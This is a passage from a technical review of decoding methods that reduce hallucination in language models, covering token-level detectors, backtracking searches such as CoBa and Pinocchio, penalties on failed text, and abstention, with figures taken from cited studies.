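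A detector can also learn directly from the hidden states of the model that writes the text, so no one has to choose what to measure. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) attach a small neural network to a middle layer to estimate the probability that the current token is hallucinated. They train this network together with small additions to the language model, so the model learns to write good answers and to represent supported and unsupported tokens differently.

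The questions were about facts from Wikipedia with references dated after 23 May 2024, too recent for the four models that wrote the training answers to have learned, so that an answer had to come from the supplied documents. Half of the questions came with documents that contained the answer, and half with similar documents that didn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the hallucinated passages in the answers. One person checked 100 of these answers and mostly agreed with the labels.

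With Qwen3-4B, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.927. Training also reduced Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate from 57% to 13%, with no detector intervening during decoding. The model hallucinated less when the documents contained the answer and was better at declining when they didn't. Ridder and colleagues measured this on questions built the same way as the training data, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of questions.

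Simpler detectors can do well too. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* tests a linear probe, a logistic regression on each token's hidden state. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for entropy. Training small additions to the model alongside the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of the supported names, dates and other details, this version caught 72% of the fabricated ones, compared with 30% for entropy.

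These probes, however, are trained to detect false details rather than details the source doesn't support. Their labels come from Claude 4 Sonnet, which checked each detail by searching the web. A probe trained this way should accept "striker Brian Graham", which is true, even if the article mentions neither his first name nor his position. The labels are also noisy. In a test with errors the researchers had planted, the labeling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

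Both kinds of detector use the hidden state that the model computes after processing a token, so they need a separate run of the model for each candidate. Pinocchio's confidence and attention checks need only one run for all the candidates that extend a text. Testing 12 candidates with a detector would take about twice the work of a beam search that continues only six of them.

Labels from several models also have to be combined. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) had four models mark errors in mathematical solutions and compared the combined marks with those of two stronger models. A plain average had an F1 of 60 for the marked tokens. Learned weights raised it to 78 because they gave less influence to the weaker markers.

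The largest detector that Min and colleagues trained on such labels had an F1 of about 65 on one set of mathematics problems, but 49 and 41 on two sets of programming tasks. When they added programming examples to the training data, the programming scores rose to 74 and 70, and the mathematics score stayed the same. Adapting a trained detector therefore takes new labels and more training, whereas Pinocchio needs someone to read about 20 samples and adjust the thresholds.

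## How far to go back after a dead end

A decoder sometimes reaches a dead end no matter how it combines its checks, and the cause is often an earlier word than the one that fails.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which the source is a short text by someone who lives with a dog, and the text doesn't mention a town or a country. A greedy decoder writes "I live in New York", because "in" is more probable than "with" after "I live". Replacing "New York" with "Munich" wouldn't help, since the source doesn't support any place. Replacing "in" with "with" fixes the problem, because the model can then write "I live with my dog".

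### CoBa's depth-first search

CoBa finds this repair with a depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then returns to the most recent choice that still has untried options. At each point, CoBa does the following:

1. It looks for a next token that passes its checks (on probability and, in CoBa-d, distance from the source) and that it hasn't already removed after exactly the same text.
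2. If it finds one, it adds the token and moves on.
3. If it finds none, it removes the last token, records the removal, and returns to step 1. If there is nothing left to remove, it continues anyway.

After "I live in", many places are about equally plausible, so none reaches the probability threshold of 0.2. CoBa removes "in", records that "in" failed after "I live", and tries "with".

Without this record, a greedy decoder would write "in" again and never get any further. A decoder that samples might choose another word by chance, but it would keep repeating the most probable mistakes. The record, like Pinocchio's list of rejected texts, doesn't stop "in" from appearing later in the sentence.

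In this example the cause is one token before the dead end, so Pinocchio's one-token step would also reach it. In another, the cause is further back. The source is a newspaper's preview of its review of the film "Looper", and the preview names the director but not the critic. Greedy decoding gave "The Boston Globe's review of 'Looper' by John Sutter", a name that isn't in the source. CoBa gave "The Boston Globe reviews 'Looper' by Rian Johnson", which correctly names the director.

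The two versions diverge right after "Globe". The "'s" in the greedy version can't have failed the check, because it was the most probable token at that point, and if it had been below the threshold, so would every alternative. CoBa must have removed it because of what came later, after backtracking through "review of 'Looper' by".

### How the cost grows

A depth-first search tries every variation of the most recent tokens before it changes an earlier one. Suppose a mistake is followed by nine more tokens, with two acceptable choices for each, and every path ends in a dead end. The search writes and removes 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,022 tokens before it gets back to the mistake. A tenth token would roughly double the total, to 2,046.

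CoBa therefore limits the total number of steps, forward and backward, to ten times the maximum length of the output. Liu and colleagues set the maximum length to 200 tokens, so the limit is 2,000 steps. The nine-token example would exceed this limit, since it takes 2,044 steps. When CoBa reaches the limit, it turns off backtracking and writes the summary with ordinary greedy decoding.

Less than 3% of outputs reach the limit at moderate thresholds. Acceptable text was hardest to find for these outputs, yet the fallback generates them with no protection. Pinocchio instead returns nothing when it reaches its own limit.

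### Between one token and a fresh start

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) shows that several ways of avoiding forbidden text are the same algorithm with different rules for how far to go back. One rule is to remove only the token that caused the error. Another is to start again from the beginning while keeping a record of every text that failed.

Suppose a model writes two letters, each A or B with probability 0.5, and the rules forbid AA. The four possible texts are equally probable, so once AA is excluded, the other three should each have a probability of one third. A decoder that removes only the last letter turns every AA into AB, which raises the probability of AB to 0.5. Starting again gives each text the correct probability, but the decoder discards everything it has written.

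A decoder that starts again from the beginning after every error needs many attempts to write a long text. If each token has a probability p of causing an error, writing d tokens takes 1/(1 − p)ᵈ attempts on average. With p = 0.02, that is about 2 attempts for 40 tokens and 57 for 200.

Melcer and colleagues' own method goes back a variable distance. After an error, it recalculates the probabilities of the earlier tokens with the failed text excluded. It then checks the tokens in order from the start. If a token's probability has fallen, the method keeps it with a probability equal to the new probability divided by the old one. Otherwise, it always keeps the token. It replaces the first token it rejects with a different one and continues from there. In the example, excluding AA lowers the probability of a first A from 1/2 to 1/3, so the decoder keeps the A two thirds of the time. The final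 probability of AB is about 0.42.

*AdapTrack* (2025) applies a similar idea to code. In its example, the model gives "matrix" a probability of 60.46%, but mostly as the start of "matrix_rank", which is invalid at that point. Excluding "matrix_rank" and the other invalid options lowers the probability of "matrix" to 0.55%, so the decoder keeps "matrix" less than 1% of the time and otherwise switches to another token.

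Melcer and colleagues compared the rules by having Mistral-7B write short texts without a particular vowel. The decoder stopped after running the model 2,000 times. Four AI researchers then rated the quality of the texts.

| After an error | Quality (1 to 5) | Model runs per token of output |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one token | 3.56 | 1.00 |
| Go back a variable distance | 4.52 | 4.20 |
| Start again | 1.72 | 321 |
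| No restriction on letters | 4.68 | 1.00 |

With the one-token rule, instructions for tying a tie without the letter I included "necktube" and "unches". The decoder could only change the token that contained the forbidden letter, so it wrote "unches" where the sentence needed "inches". Starting again did worst because it often used up its 2,000 runs after a few words.

Starting again took much less computation when errors were rarer. In a test that forbade made-up function names in code, it took 1.56 model runs per token, compared with 1.08 for going back a variable distance, and the programs worked about equally often (26.1% and 25.9%). With the one-token rule, 22.1% of programs worked, barely more than the 21.4% with no restriction. These figures cover only the tasks where the methods' outputs differed.

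The variable-distance rule would be slow on "I live in" if the decoder rejected one place at a time. If "New York" has a probability of 0.15 after "in", excluding it hardly changes the probability of "in". CoBa can remove "in" immediately because its probability check can rule out every place at once.

### Backtracking in program code

Program code is a good test of how far to go back, because a computer can run an unfinished program and report an error. But the reported line may not be the cause. For example, a program can crash on line eight because of a variable it set on line three. In *ROCODE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2024) found that returning to the last point without an error is usually not enough.

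*Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on ROCODE to measure how much the model's own uncertainty helps. The model writes one line at a time, and after each line the decoder checks the syntax, runs the task's example tests, and looks for repetition. The decoder keeps the line if the checks pass and otherwise goes back to the location in the error report.

If the report gives no usable location, or the same location has failed more than twice in a row, the decoder goes back to the statement where the model was most uncertain. Program checks determine whether the decoder goes back, and uncertainty helps determine where. Wu and colleagues compared eight measures of uncertainty. The highest token entropy in a statement and the average negative log probability of its tokens did best overall, but neither was best in every case.

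They then tested the parts separately with CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. Pass@1 is the share of tasks where the model's single program passes every hidden test, which the decoder never uses.

| Version | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 0.23 |
| Program checks without backtracking | 0.25 |
| Backtracking guided by uncertainty | 0.27 |
| Backtracking guided by program checks | 0.33 |
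| Both, without a penalty on failed paths | 0.37 |
| Both, with the penalty | 0.39 |

Most of the improvement comes from the program checks. Using uncertainty alongside them solves about ten more of the 164 tasks. That's a modest difference for a single run of one model on one benchmark, and Wu and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

A decoder that backtracks also writes more tokens, so Wu and colleagues ran a separate comparison in which every strategy had a budget of 1,536 tokens per task. They again used CodeLlama-7B, but added a little randomness to the decoding.

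| Benchmark | Strategy | Tasks solved | Average tokens written | Average times it went back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Start again | 23.17% | 1,224 | – |
| HumanEval | Return to the reported error | 32.32% | 935 | 72 |
| HumanEval | Full method | 41.46% | 644 | 13 |
| CodeForces2305 | Start again | 2.22% | 1,427 | – |
| CodeForces2305 | Return to the reported error | 2.22% | 1,399 | 97 |
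| CodeForces2305 | Full method | 4.44% | 1,305 | 51 |

The full method solved the most tasks and wrote the fewest tokens. On HumanEval, the decoder that always returned to the reported error went back more than five times as often as the full method, probably because it kept rewriting the same few lines when the cause was earlier in the code. The CodeForces result is weak evidence because 2.22% and 4.44% are only two and four of the 90 problems. In the main experiments, the full method also had a higher pass@1 than starting again for all seven models on all five programming benchmarks.

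However, the distance isn't the only difference between the full method and starting again. The restarting decoder wrote complete programs before discarding them, and it didn't penalize text that had failed. Jiang and colleagues' version of restarting changed only the point that the decoder returned to. With the same model and benchmark, they found:

| Where the decoder goes back to | Pass rate |
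|---|---|
| The reported error, then the most uncertain statement if the error recurs | 57.3% |
| The statement with the reported error | 51.2% |
| The beginning | 50.6% |
| The most uncertain statement | 49.4% |

Here, restarting did about as well as returning to the reported error. So in Wu and colleagues' comparison, much of the advantage over restarting may come from stopping at the first error and penalizing the text that led to it. The evidence for combining the two rules is stronger, because the combination did best in both studies.

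### Prose has no tests to run

These results may not carry over to summaries. A summarizer can't run half a sentence to see whether it fails, so it has to use signals such as confidence or attention to decide whether and where to go back. In Wu and colleagues' test, using uncertainty without the program checks raised pass@1 only from 0.23 to 0.27. When Jiang and colleagues used entropy instead of program checks to detect errors, the pass rate fell from 57.3% to 45.1%. They point out that not every high-entropy token leads to an error.

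Uncertainty also reveals some errors better than others. Among the errors that triggered backtracking in Wu and colleagues' study, the average uncertainty was 1.85 for invalid syntax but only 0.94 for undefined names. An undefined name is perhaps the closest thing in code to a hallucinated detail, because it refers to something that doesn't exist. A compiler catches undefined names even when the model is confident, but a summarizer has no such check for a detail like "midfielder".

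Wu and colleagues also measured how close the most uncertain statement was to the reported error. On HumanEval, it was within three lines 86% of the time. This result is weaker than it seems, because many HumanEval programs are only a few lines long, and only 226 of the 1,346 cases had a reported error line to compare with.

A model that scores unfinished text could partly replace the missing tests. *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (Pu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores an answer at regular intervals using a reward model, which is trained to rate the quality of text. If the answer is middling, the method keeps everything before the first interval in which the score falls and rewrites the rest with more randomness. It also limits the number of attempts.

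This rule can reach an early mistake without trying every variation of what follows. In the dog example, "I live in" contains nothing false yet, so the score might not fall until "New York". The decoder would still remove "in" if it were in the same interval as "New York". Pu and colleagues tested the method on reasoning, question answering and following instructions, where it was as accurate as writing many complete answers and picking the best, and used far fewer tokens. They didn't test it on summaries, where the scorer would have to judge whether the source supports an unfinished sentence.

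### Going back further each time

Another solution is to go back a short way at first, then further if the problem returns. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) does this for image captions. When the captioning model generates the name of an object, *CLOSE* prompts the same model separately to check whether the object is in the image. It combines the answer with the output of a classifier run on the model's hidden states, and rejects the objects with the highest combined risk.

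How far the decoder goes back depends on how many times it has caught a rejected object in the current sentence:

- The first time, it removes the object's name.
- From the second to the fourth time, it goes back to the start of the noun phrase and blocks the phrase's original first token.
- From the fifth time, it ends the sentence before the rejected part. If what remains can't stand as a sentence, it deletes the whole sentence, unless it's the first one in the caption.

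The start of a noun phrase is a sensible place to return to because the phrase's first words can already commit the model to an object. If the caption has reached "a large cruise", removing only "ship" leaves few other ways to continue.

Wang and Lai compared this with going back only one word each time, using 100 images for each combination of model and dataset:

| Model and images | Hallucinated objects, further each time | Hallucinated objects, one word only | Real objects, further each time | Real objects, one word only |
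|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | 9 | 40 | 211 | 232 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | 6 | 8 | 301 | 310 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, COCO | 8 | 9 | 195 | 194 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, AMBER | 7 | 11 | 437 | 456 |

Going back further helped a lot in one case and slightly in the other three. In three of the four, it also removed mentions of some real objects, since deleting a phrase or sentence removes supported words along with the unsupported one. The one-word version also lacked a check on the fluency of rewritten sentences, so the distance may not explain the whole difference.

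### Hard bans and soft penalties

After going back, the decoder must avoid writing the same thing again. CoBa and Pinocchio ban a token outright, but only after a particular text. Wang and Lai ban the object's name for the rest of the caption, as Yang and colleagues do in Verifier-Guided Decoding. This keeps the name out of the next sentence, but the model often refers to the object in other words.

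In one of Wang and Lai's examples, LLaVA hallucinated a bowl in a refrigerator. After the ban on "bowl", it wrote "bowel", and later "bowels". Other captions contained "hand bag" in place of "handbag". Qwen3-VL named a banned object in Chinese in 83 of 1,004 captions until Wang and Lai also blocked tokens with letters outside the basic English alphabet.

To keep a rejected object from returning under another form, the decoder looks up each new word in a table of synonyms and related words, and compares spellings to catch misspelled and split names. Without these checks, the number of captions that mentioned a rejected object under another form rose from 0–3 per 100 to 4–26 per 100.

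A ban can also push the model toward a different hallucination. For a photograph of a kitchen, the decoder rejected "toaster", then "oven", then "microwave", and Qwen3-VL finally wrote "blender". There was no blender either, but the word wasn't on the decoder's list of objects to check. On 500 images, this method removed all hallucinations of listed objects, but hallucinations of unlisted objects rose from 153 to 210. With a much larger list, total hallucinations fell from 312 to 9, but mentions of real objects also fell by 24%.

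A soft penalty makes failed text less probable without forbidding it. This matters in code, where a failed line may contain brackets and variable names that the correct line also needs. If a token repeats the failed text, Jiang and colleagues multiply its probability by 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of places after the return point. The first token is therefore unaffected, and the penalty is strongest close to the error. A token ten places after the first keeps about 35% of its probability before the decoder rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

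Wu and colleagues penalize only the token that begins the failed text, multiplying its weight by 0.9 after each failure. With greedy decoding, which they used in their main experiments, it can take several failures before the penalty changes which token is chosen. If the token has a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3, it has to fail seven times before the runner-up overtakes it.

For summaries, whether a hard ban or a soft penalty is better probably depends on why a word failed. If "midfielder" fails the support check, it will fail again after the same text, so a hard ban only saves time. But a word that passed the check and led to a dead end may still work with a different continuation. In the worked example for Pinocchio, a soft penalty on "have signed Hibernian" would have left a chance of returning to it and finding "have signed Hibernian player". Neither Jiang and colleagues nor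 Wu and colleagues tested soft penalties on prose.

### Restoring the model's state

A model with standard attention can go back quickly because it doesn't have to reprocess the source and the remaining text. It stores a key and a value vector for every token in the KV cache. Each token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so removing the end of the text doesn't change the vectors for the rest. Yang and colleagues cut the cache back to the point before the rejected object and generate new text from there.

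This doesn't work for models with recurrent layers, such as Qwen3.5-9B, which combines them with standard attention. A recurrent layer merges all the text so far into a fixed-size state, which it updates with every token. The decoder therefore has no separate entry to delete for the last word, and it can't easily subtract that word's effect from the state.

Wang and Lai solve this by saving a copy of the recurrent state at each of the last 16 steps. To go back, the decoder loads the copy from the right step and cuts the KV cache of the standard attention layers to match. They tested this at four points in each of four captions, and the next 30 tokens always matched those from a run without backtracking.

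Processing the earlier text again in one pass was less reliable and led to different words in 3 of the 16 cases. The model calculates slightly differently when it reads many tokens at once, and small rounding differences can change which token scores highest. A decoder that needs to go back more than 16 tokens would have to use more memory to save more copies, or accept that the text may change for reasons unrelated to the source.

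## Declining to produce text

For some inputs, no amount of backtracking leads to a supported text, and the safest output is nothing. King and colleagues' Pinocchio withholds text under three rules:

- If the search reaches a dead end after using up its backtracks, it stops and returns nothing.
- If the search finishes but went back more than twice, and the average entropy of the summary's tokens is high, the program discards the summary.
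- If an output has several sentences, the program deletes any sentence with an entropy above 2.75.

With natural logarithms, an entropy of 2.75 corresponds to an even choice among about 16 tokens at every step, so the program deletes only sentences the model was very uncertain about. King and colleagues give "more than twice" as an example and don't say how high the average entropy of a whole summary has to be. Under this rule, the program always keeps a summary written without backtracking, however uncertain the model was.

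Coverage, the share of inputs that get an output, differs greatly between the full test sets:

| Test set | Inputs | Outputs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 10,990 | 10,943 | 99.6% |
| XSum | 11,333 | 8,345 | 73.6% |
| SCD | 5,839 | 2,335 | 40.0% |

The datasets fall in the same order when ranked by how common unsupported words are in their reference summaries. These words are rare in CNN/Daily Mail and most common in SCD. SCD's separate computer science test set suggests that the source documents matter too. It pairs each concept with the papers that probably introduced it, which tend to support a description better than the papers Wikipedia cites. Pinocchio described 207 of the 268 concepts that people rated, or 77%. SCD's two test sets also differ in subject, so better sources may not explain the whole gap.

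The skipped inputs also seem to be harder than average, since BART's own summaries of them were less consistent than usual. King and colleagues don't report how many inputs each rule removed. XSum summaries have only one sentence, so the backtrack limit and the rule for whole summaries must account for the 2,988 missing ones.

### Deleting the definition

Deleting single sentences keeps more text than discarding the whole output, but it can remove the sentence the reader needs most. The first sentence of a description in SCD normally defines the concept. King and colleagues found that their filter sometimes deleted this sentence, which made the descriptions less relevant.

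They don't explain why the first sentence would have high entropy. It is possibly because a definition is often short, so a few high-entropy tokens have a large effect on its average. Suppose three tokens in a sentence have an entropy of 6 and the rest have an entropy of 1. The average is 2.9 if the sentence has eight tokens, and the program deletes it, but only 1.75 if it has 20 tokens, and the program keeps it.

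The remaining sentences can also depend on the deleted one. If the description continues with "It was introduced to speed up training", the reader no longer knows what "it" is. The model also generated that sentence with its own definition in context, so if the definition was wrong, the sentence may repeat the mistake with high confidence and pass the filter. Withholding the whole description if its first sentence fails the filter would avoid both problems, but it would reduce coverage further.

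### The trade-off between coverage and error

Evaluating a system that abstains requires measuring both its coverage and its error rate on the inputs it answered. For summaries, the error rate is the share of outputs that aren't fully consistent with the source, or one minus precision.

Suppose a summarizer writes ten summaries, and a program discards any whose average entropy exceeds a threshold. In this invented example, the six consistent summaries have entropies of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.9, and the four inconsistent ones have entropies of 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 2.8.

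| Threshold | Coverage | Inconsistent outputs | Error among outputs | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 100% | 4 of 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% | 30% |
| 0.85 | 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% | 30% |

Each row is a point on a curve, and changing the threshold moves the system along it. Lowering the threshold from 3.0 to 2.0 removes two bad summaries and no good ones. Any threshold that brings the error below 25% also discards good summaries. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 raises the error, because the program discards two good summaries and keeps a confident hallucination.

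If the program discarded summaries at random, the error would stay around 40% at every level of coverage. A better signal of support leaves fewer errors at the same coverage. A lower error rate on its own doesn't show that a system has become better at detecting its mistakes, because it may just be discarding more summaries.

Recall, the share of all inputs that get a fully consistent output, equals coverage times precision. Discarding finished summaries cannot increase recall, but Pinocchio could, because its search also changes the content of the summaries.

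Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviewed 116 works and classified only three as mainly about the decision to answer. Huang argues that coverage has to be measured separately from faithfulness to the source and from factual correctness.

### Too little probability on allowed tokens

Pinocchio abstains only after repeated failures. Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Truth-Aware Decoding*, propose a trigger that can act earlier. Their decoder relies on an oracle, a program that checks every possible next token against a knowledge base and marks it as allowed or not. It then works as follows:

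1. Add up the model's probabilities for all the allowed tokens.
2. If the total is at least τ, write the most probable allowed token and continue.
3. If the total is below τ, retrieve documents, update the oracle with them and try again.
4. If retrieval brings no improvement, abstain.

In the earlier example, the playing positions had a combined probability of 0.90 after "have signed Hibernian", which left 0.10 for everything else. With τ = 0.2, this decoder would look for more evidence, whereas Pinocchio would go back and choose other words. Using the total also avoids CoBa's problem with several equally good wordings. If the oracle allows them all, their probabilities add up to nearly one and the decoder continues.

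Retrieval is less suitable for summaries. A retrieved page might confirm that Graham was a striker, and the oracle would allow the word even though the article doesn't contain it. To keep a summary consistent with its source, the decoder would have to search only the source.

Alpay and Alakkad also describe a simpler version without the threshold. When no token is allowed, it stops and returns the text so far, which could be half a sentence.

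They prove that if the oracle never allows an inconsistent token, the output is always consistent with the knowledge base. They also prove that the decoder can't write true continuations that the oracle wrongly forbids. The hard part is building a reliable oracle, and their results are worked examples, not measurements of a working system.

The best threshold for abstaining depends on how much an abstention is worth. For example, out of 1,000 prompts, a decoder that answers everything gets 890 right, while a decoder that abstains on 80 gets 864 of the other 920 right. Abstaining therefore loses 26 right answers and avoids 54 wrong ones. If an abstention counts as a failure, the second decoder scores lower, at 86.4% against 89%. If an abstention earns half a point, the second decoder scores higher, with 904 points against 890. The two score the same when an abstention earns 26/80 of a point,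 or about a third.

### Mixing in an abstaining prompt

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, let the model abstain in words. Their method, contrastive decoding with abstention, runs the model on three prompts at every step. One contains only the question, so the model has to answer from memory. Another adds a document. The last also tells the model to abstain if it lacks the information. Each prompt gives every token a score, and the decoder mixes them:

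score = w_m · memory + w_d · document + (1 − w_m − w_d) · abstaining.

The weights depend on how much information the question and the document add. To estimate this, the method compares the entropy for the real prompt with the entropy when placeholders replace the question and document. This gives a confidence r for each source of knowledge, and the weight for memory is

w_m = r_m² / (r_m + r_d),

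with the same formula for the document. If r is 0.1 for memory and 0.8 for the document, the weights are about 0.01 and 0.71, which leaves 0.28 for the abstaining prompt. If both are 0.1, the abstaining prompt gets 0.90. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, memory and the document both favored the wrong answer "Andie", but the mixture shifted toward abstaining.

To test the method, they built sets of questions in which a quarter had no answer in either the model's memory or the supplied passage. They don't report coverage as defined here, but it follows from their accuracy and F1 scores. For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the approximate results are:

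| Method | Coverage | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the passage | 99% | 50% |
| Memory and passage scores mixed | 100% | 38% |
| Abstain if the first token has high entropy | 66% | 32% |
| Prompt with an instruction to abstain | 52% | 27% |
| All three scores mixed | 70% | 24% |

The last row shows a version that carries over part of the weights from the previous step. It had higher coverage and fewer errors than either the entropy threshold or the abstaining prompt alone, so it improved the trade-off between the two measures. Some of this improvement comes from better answers, since mixing memory with the passage already reduced the error from 50% to 38% without any abstaining. But with Llama 2 7B on another dataset, HotpotQA, the abstaining prompt alone did better on Kim and colleagues' measure of abstention.

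The method takes roughly twice as much computation as greedy decoding. Kim and colleagues tested it only on questions with short answers. In a summary, the model may have written most of the text before it reaches an unsupported detail, and mixing in an abstaining prompt at that point can't withdraw the earlier text.

The method also counts a correct answer from memory as a success. A summarizer that must stay consistent with its source would need to leave out the memory prompt.

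### Abstaining after the answer is complete

Token-Guard's score for a complete answer combines a factual score f with a logical score g, which measures how well neighboring segments fit together:

G = f · g / (f + g − f · g).

If G is below 0.7, the decoder tries again. It returns "cannot answer" if no attempt reaches 0.7 within two rounds, or if f and g are both below 0.5.

This is a stricter test than it seems. If f and g are both 0.8, G is only 0.67. A segment needs a score of just 0.75 to survive, but if f is 0.75 for the whole answer, g has to be at least 0.91. (This treats f as a weighted average of the segment scores. The formula that Zhu and colleagues print also divides by the number of segments, which would make every answer with two or more segments fail.)

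Their main results don't show whether the refusals were justified, because "cannot answer" scores about as low on F1 as a wrong answer, even when the source doesn't contain the information.

CoBa never declines to produce text. It falls back to greedy decoding instead, which keeps its coverage at 100%. If Liu and colleagues had returned nothing in those cases, coverage at moderate thresholds would still have been above 97%, because few outputs reached the step limit. That figure isn't directly comparable with Pinocchio's 73.6% on XSum. Liu and colleagues put the reference summary back at the start of each XSum article, so the source contained more of the details a summary might mention. They also used models that hadn't been fine-tuned on XSum's references.

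### Constraints can make a model abstain less

A model can also abstain by writing that it doesn't know, but a support check might prevent this. If someone asks for Graham's position, a good reply is that the article doesn't mention it. But the words "article" and "mention" may not appear in the source, so a strict check could reject them. Pinocchio avoids this by returning an empty output.

Even when a constraint permits abstention, it can make a model less likely to abstain. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, studied this with models that choose a software tool for a user's request. Each request came with ten tools, and the correct response was "None" if none of them was suitable. Developers often use a grammar that forces the output to be one of the listed options. This also shortens the output, so Lee tested three conditions with the same prompt:

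- The model could write up to 256 tokens.
- The model had to stop at the end of the first line.
- The model had to stop at the end of the first line and write one of the ten tool names or "None".

The difference between the first two conditions is the effect of the length limit, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the grammar. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on 200 requests where the model should have abstained.

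| Model | Language | Length limit | Grammar | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

For the smallest model in Korean, the length limit did a lot of damage and the grammar undid it, so a simple comparison with and without the constraint would have shown almost no effect. Lee examined 698 cases where adding the grammar turned a failed abstention into a correct one. In 545 of them, the model's output without the grammar contained no readable answer. In those cases the grammar made the output readable, but this isn't evidence that it improved the model's judgment.

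Compared with free writing, the combined constraints made every model 10 to 63 points better at choosing a tool when one was needed, but in most cases worse at abstaining. Lee interprets this as a shift in the decision threshold toward naming a tool, which trades accuracy in abstaining for accuracy in choosing tools.

Lee also measured how much probability the model gave to forbidden first tokens. In an exploratory analysis, this probability strongly predicted the harm from the grammar, but only above about 0.48. This gives some support to Alpay and Alakkad's idea of abstaining when the allowed tokens have too little probability. But the evidence comes from small models of one family choosing between tool names, which is much simpler than writing summaries.

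### Training models to abstain

Developers can train the model to recognize when the evidence is insufficient, instead of adding a rule to the decoder. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. To build the training data, they retrieve passages for each question, including the supporting passage in half of the cases and leaving it out of the other half. Unanswerable questions would be too easy to recognize if they were paired with random passages.

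The model must either quote its evidence and answer, or state that the evidence is insufficient. In the second case, it may still add a guess from memory, labeled as such. The reward is 0.5 for following the format, plus 1 for choosing the right option. If the model correctly chooses to answer, the reward also includes an amount c that depends on how closely its quotation and answer match the references.

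The reward affects where the model ends up on the trade-off. If the evidence is sufficient with probability q, answering earns 0.5 + q(1 + c) on average, and declaring the evidence insufficient earns 0.5 + (1 − q). Answering therefore earns more when q is above 1/(2 + c). With c = 1, this threshold is one third, so the reward encourages the model to answer even when the evidence is probably insufficient. A penalty for unsupported answers would raise the threshold.

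Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, tested whether training of this kind improves the trade-off. Their benchmark has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. Models could search a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025, and the unanswerable questions were about features documented later. One was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The copy listed leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but not copper.

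A reply counted as a correct abstention only if it acknowledged that the information was missing. Qwen3 32B instead wrote that copper horse armor wasn't a recognized item and would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues counted such replies as failures, because an old copy of a wiki can't show that something doesn't exist today.

Three of the models they tested had extra training to make them abstain. Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model it was compared with. However, it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Several models without this special training show the same trade-off:

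| Model | Correct abstentions | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.0% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.3% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 87.7% | 78.7% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% |

Trust-Align 3B scored less than two points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on correct abstentions but attempted 35 points fewer of the answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues conclude that training moved all three models along the trade-off between abstaining and answering without improving it. But they compared the models with a curve formed by other, mostly larger models. To test whether training improved a small model's own judgment, researchers would also need to vary how readily the untrained version abstains and compare the two curves.

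Kim and colleagues compared training and decoding more directly. They trained Llama 3 8B to reply "unknown" when it lacked the relevant knowledge. On Natural Questions, the trained model had an abstention F1 score of 43.9. Contrastive decoding with abstention scored 55.5 and also did better on the answerable questions.

DeclineCraft also gives a reason to be cautious about retrieving more evidence before abstaining, which is what Truth-Aware Decoding does. With one round of retrieval, models correctly abstained on 56.4% of the unanswerable questions on average. When they could request up to two more rounds, this fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After further searches, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used that to answer.

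## Effects on consistency, fluency and recall

King and colleagues had people rate summaries that BART wrote with ordinary beam search and with Pinocchio. They used 282 XSum articles and 268 computer science concepts from the smaller SCD test set, not the Wikipedia one on which Pinocchio's coverage was only 40%. Pinocchio returned nothing for 71 of the articles and 61 of the concepts.

### What the annotators found

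Three expert annotators divided the outputs among themselves, so one person rated each output. They scored consistency on a five-point scale:

- 5: the source supports everything.
- 4: minor details lack full support, such as a wrong acronym.
- 3: some details are correct, but key details are made up.
- 2: most of the text is made up.
- 1: all of it is made up.

Fluency scores also ran from 1 to 5, where 4 meant small errors that didn't affect understanding. For relevance, the annotators could give only 1, 3 or 5.

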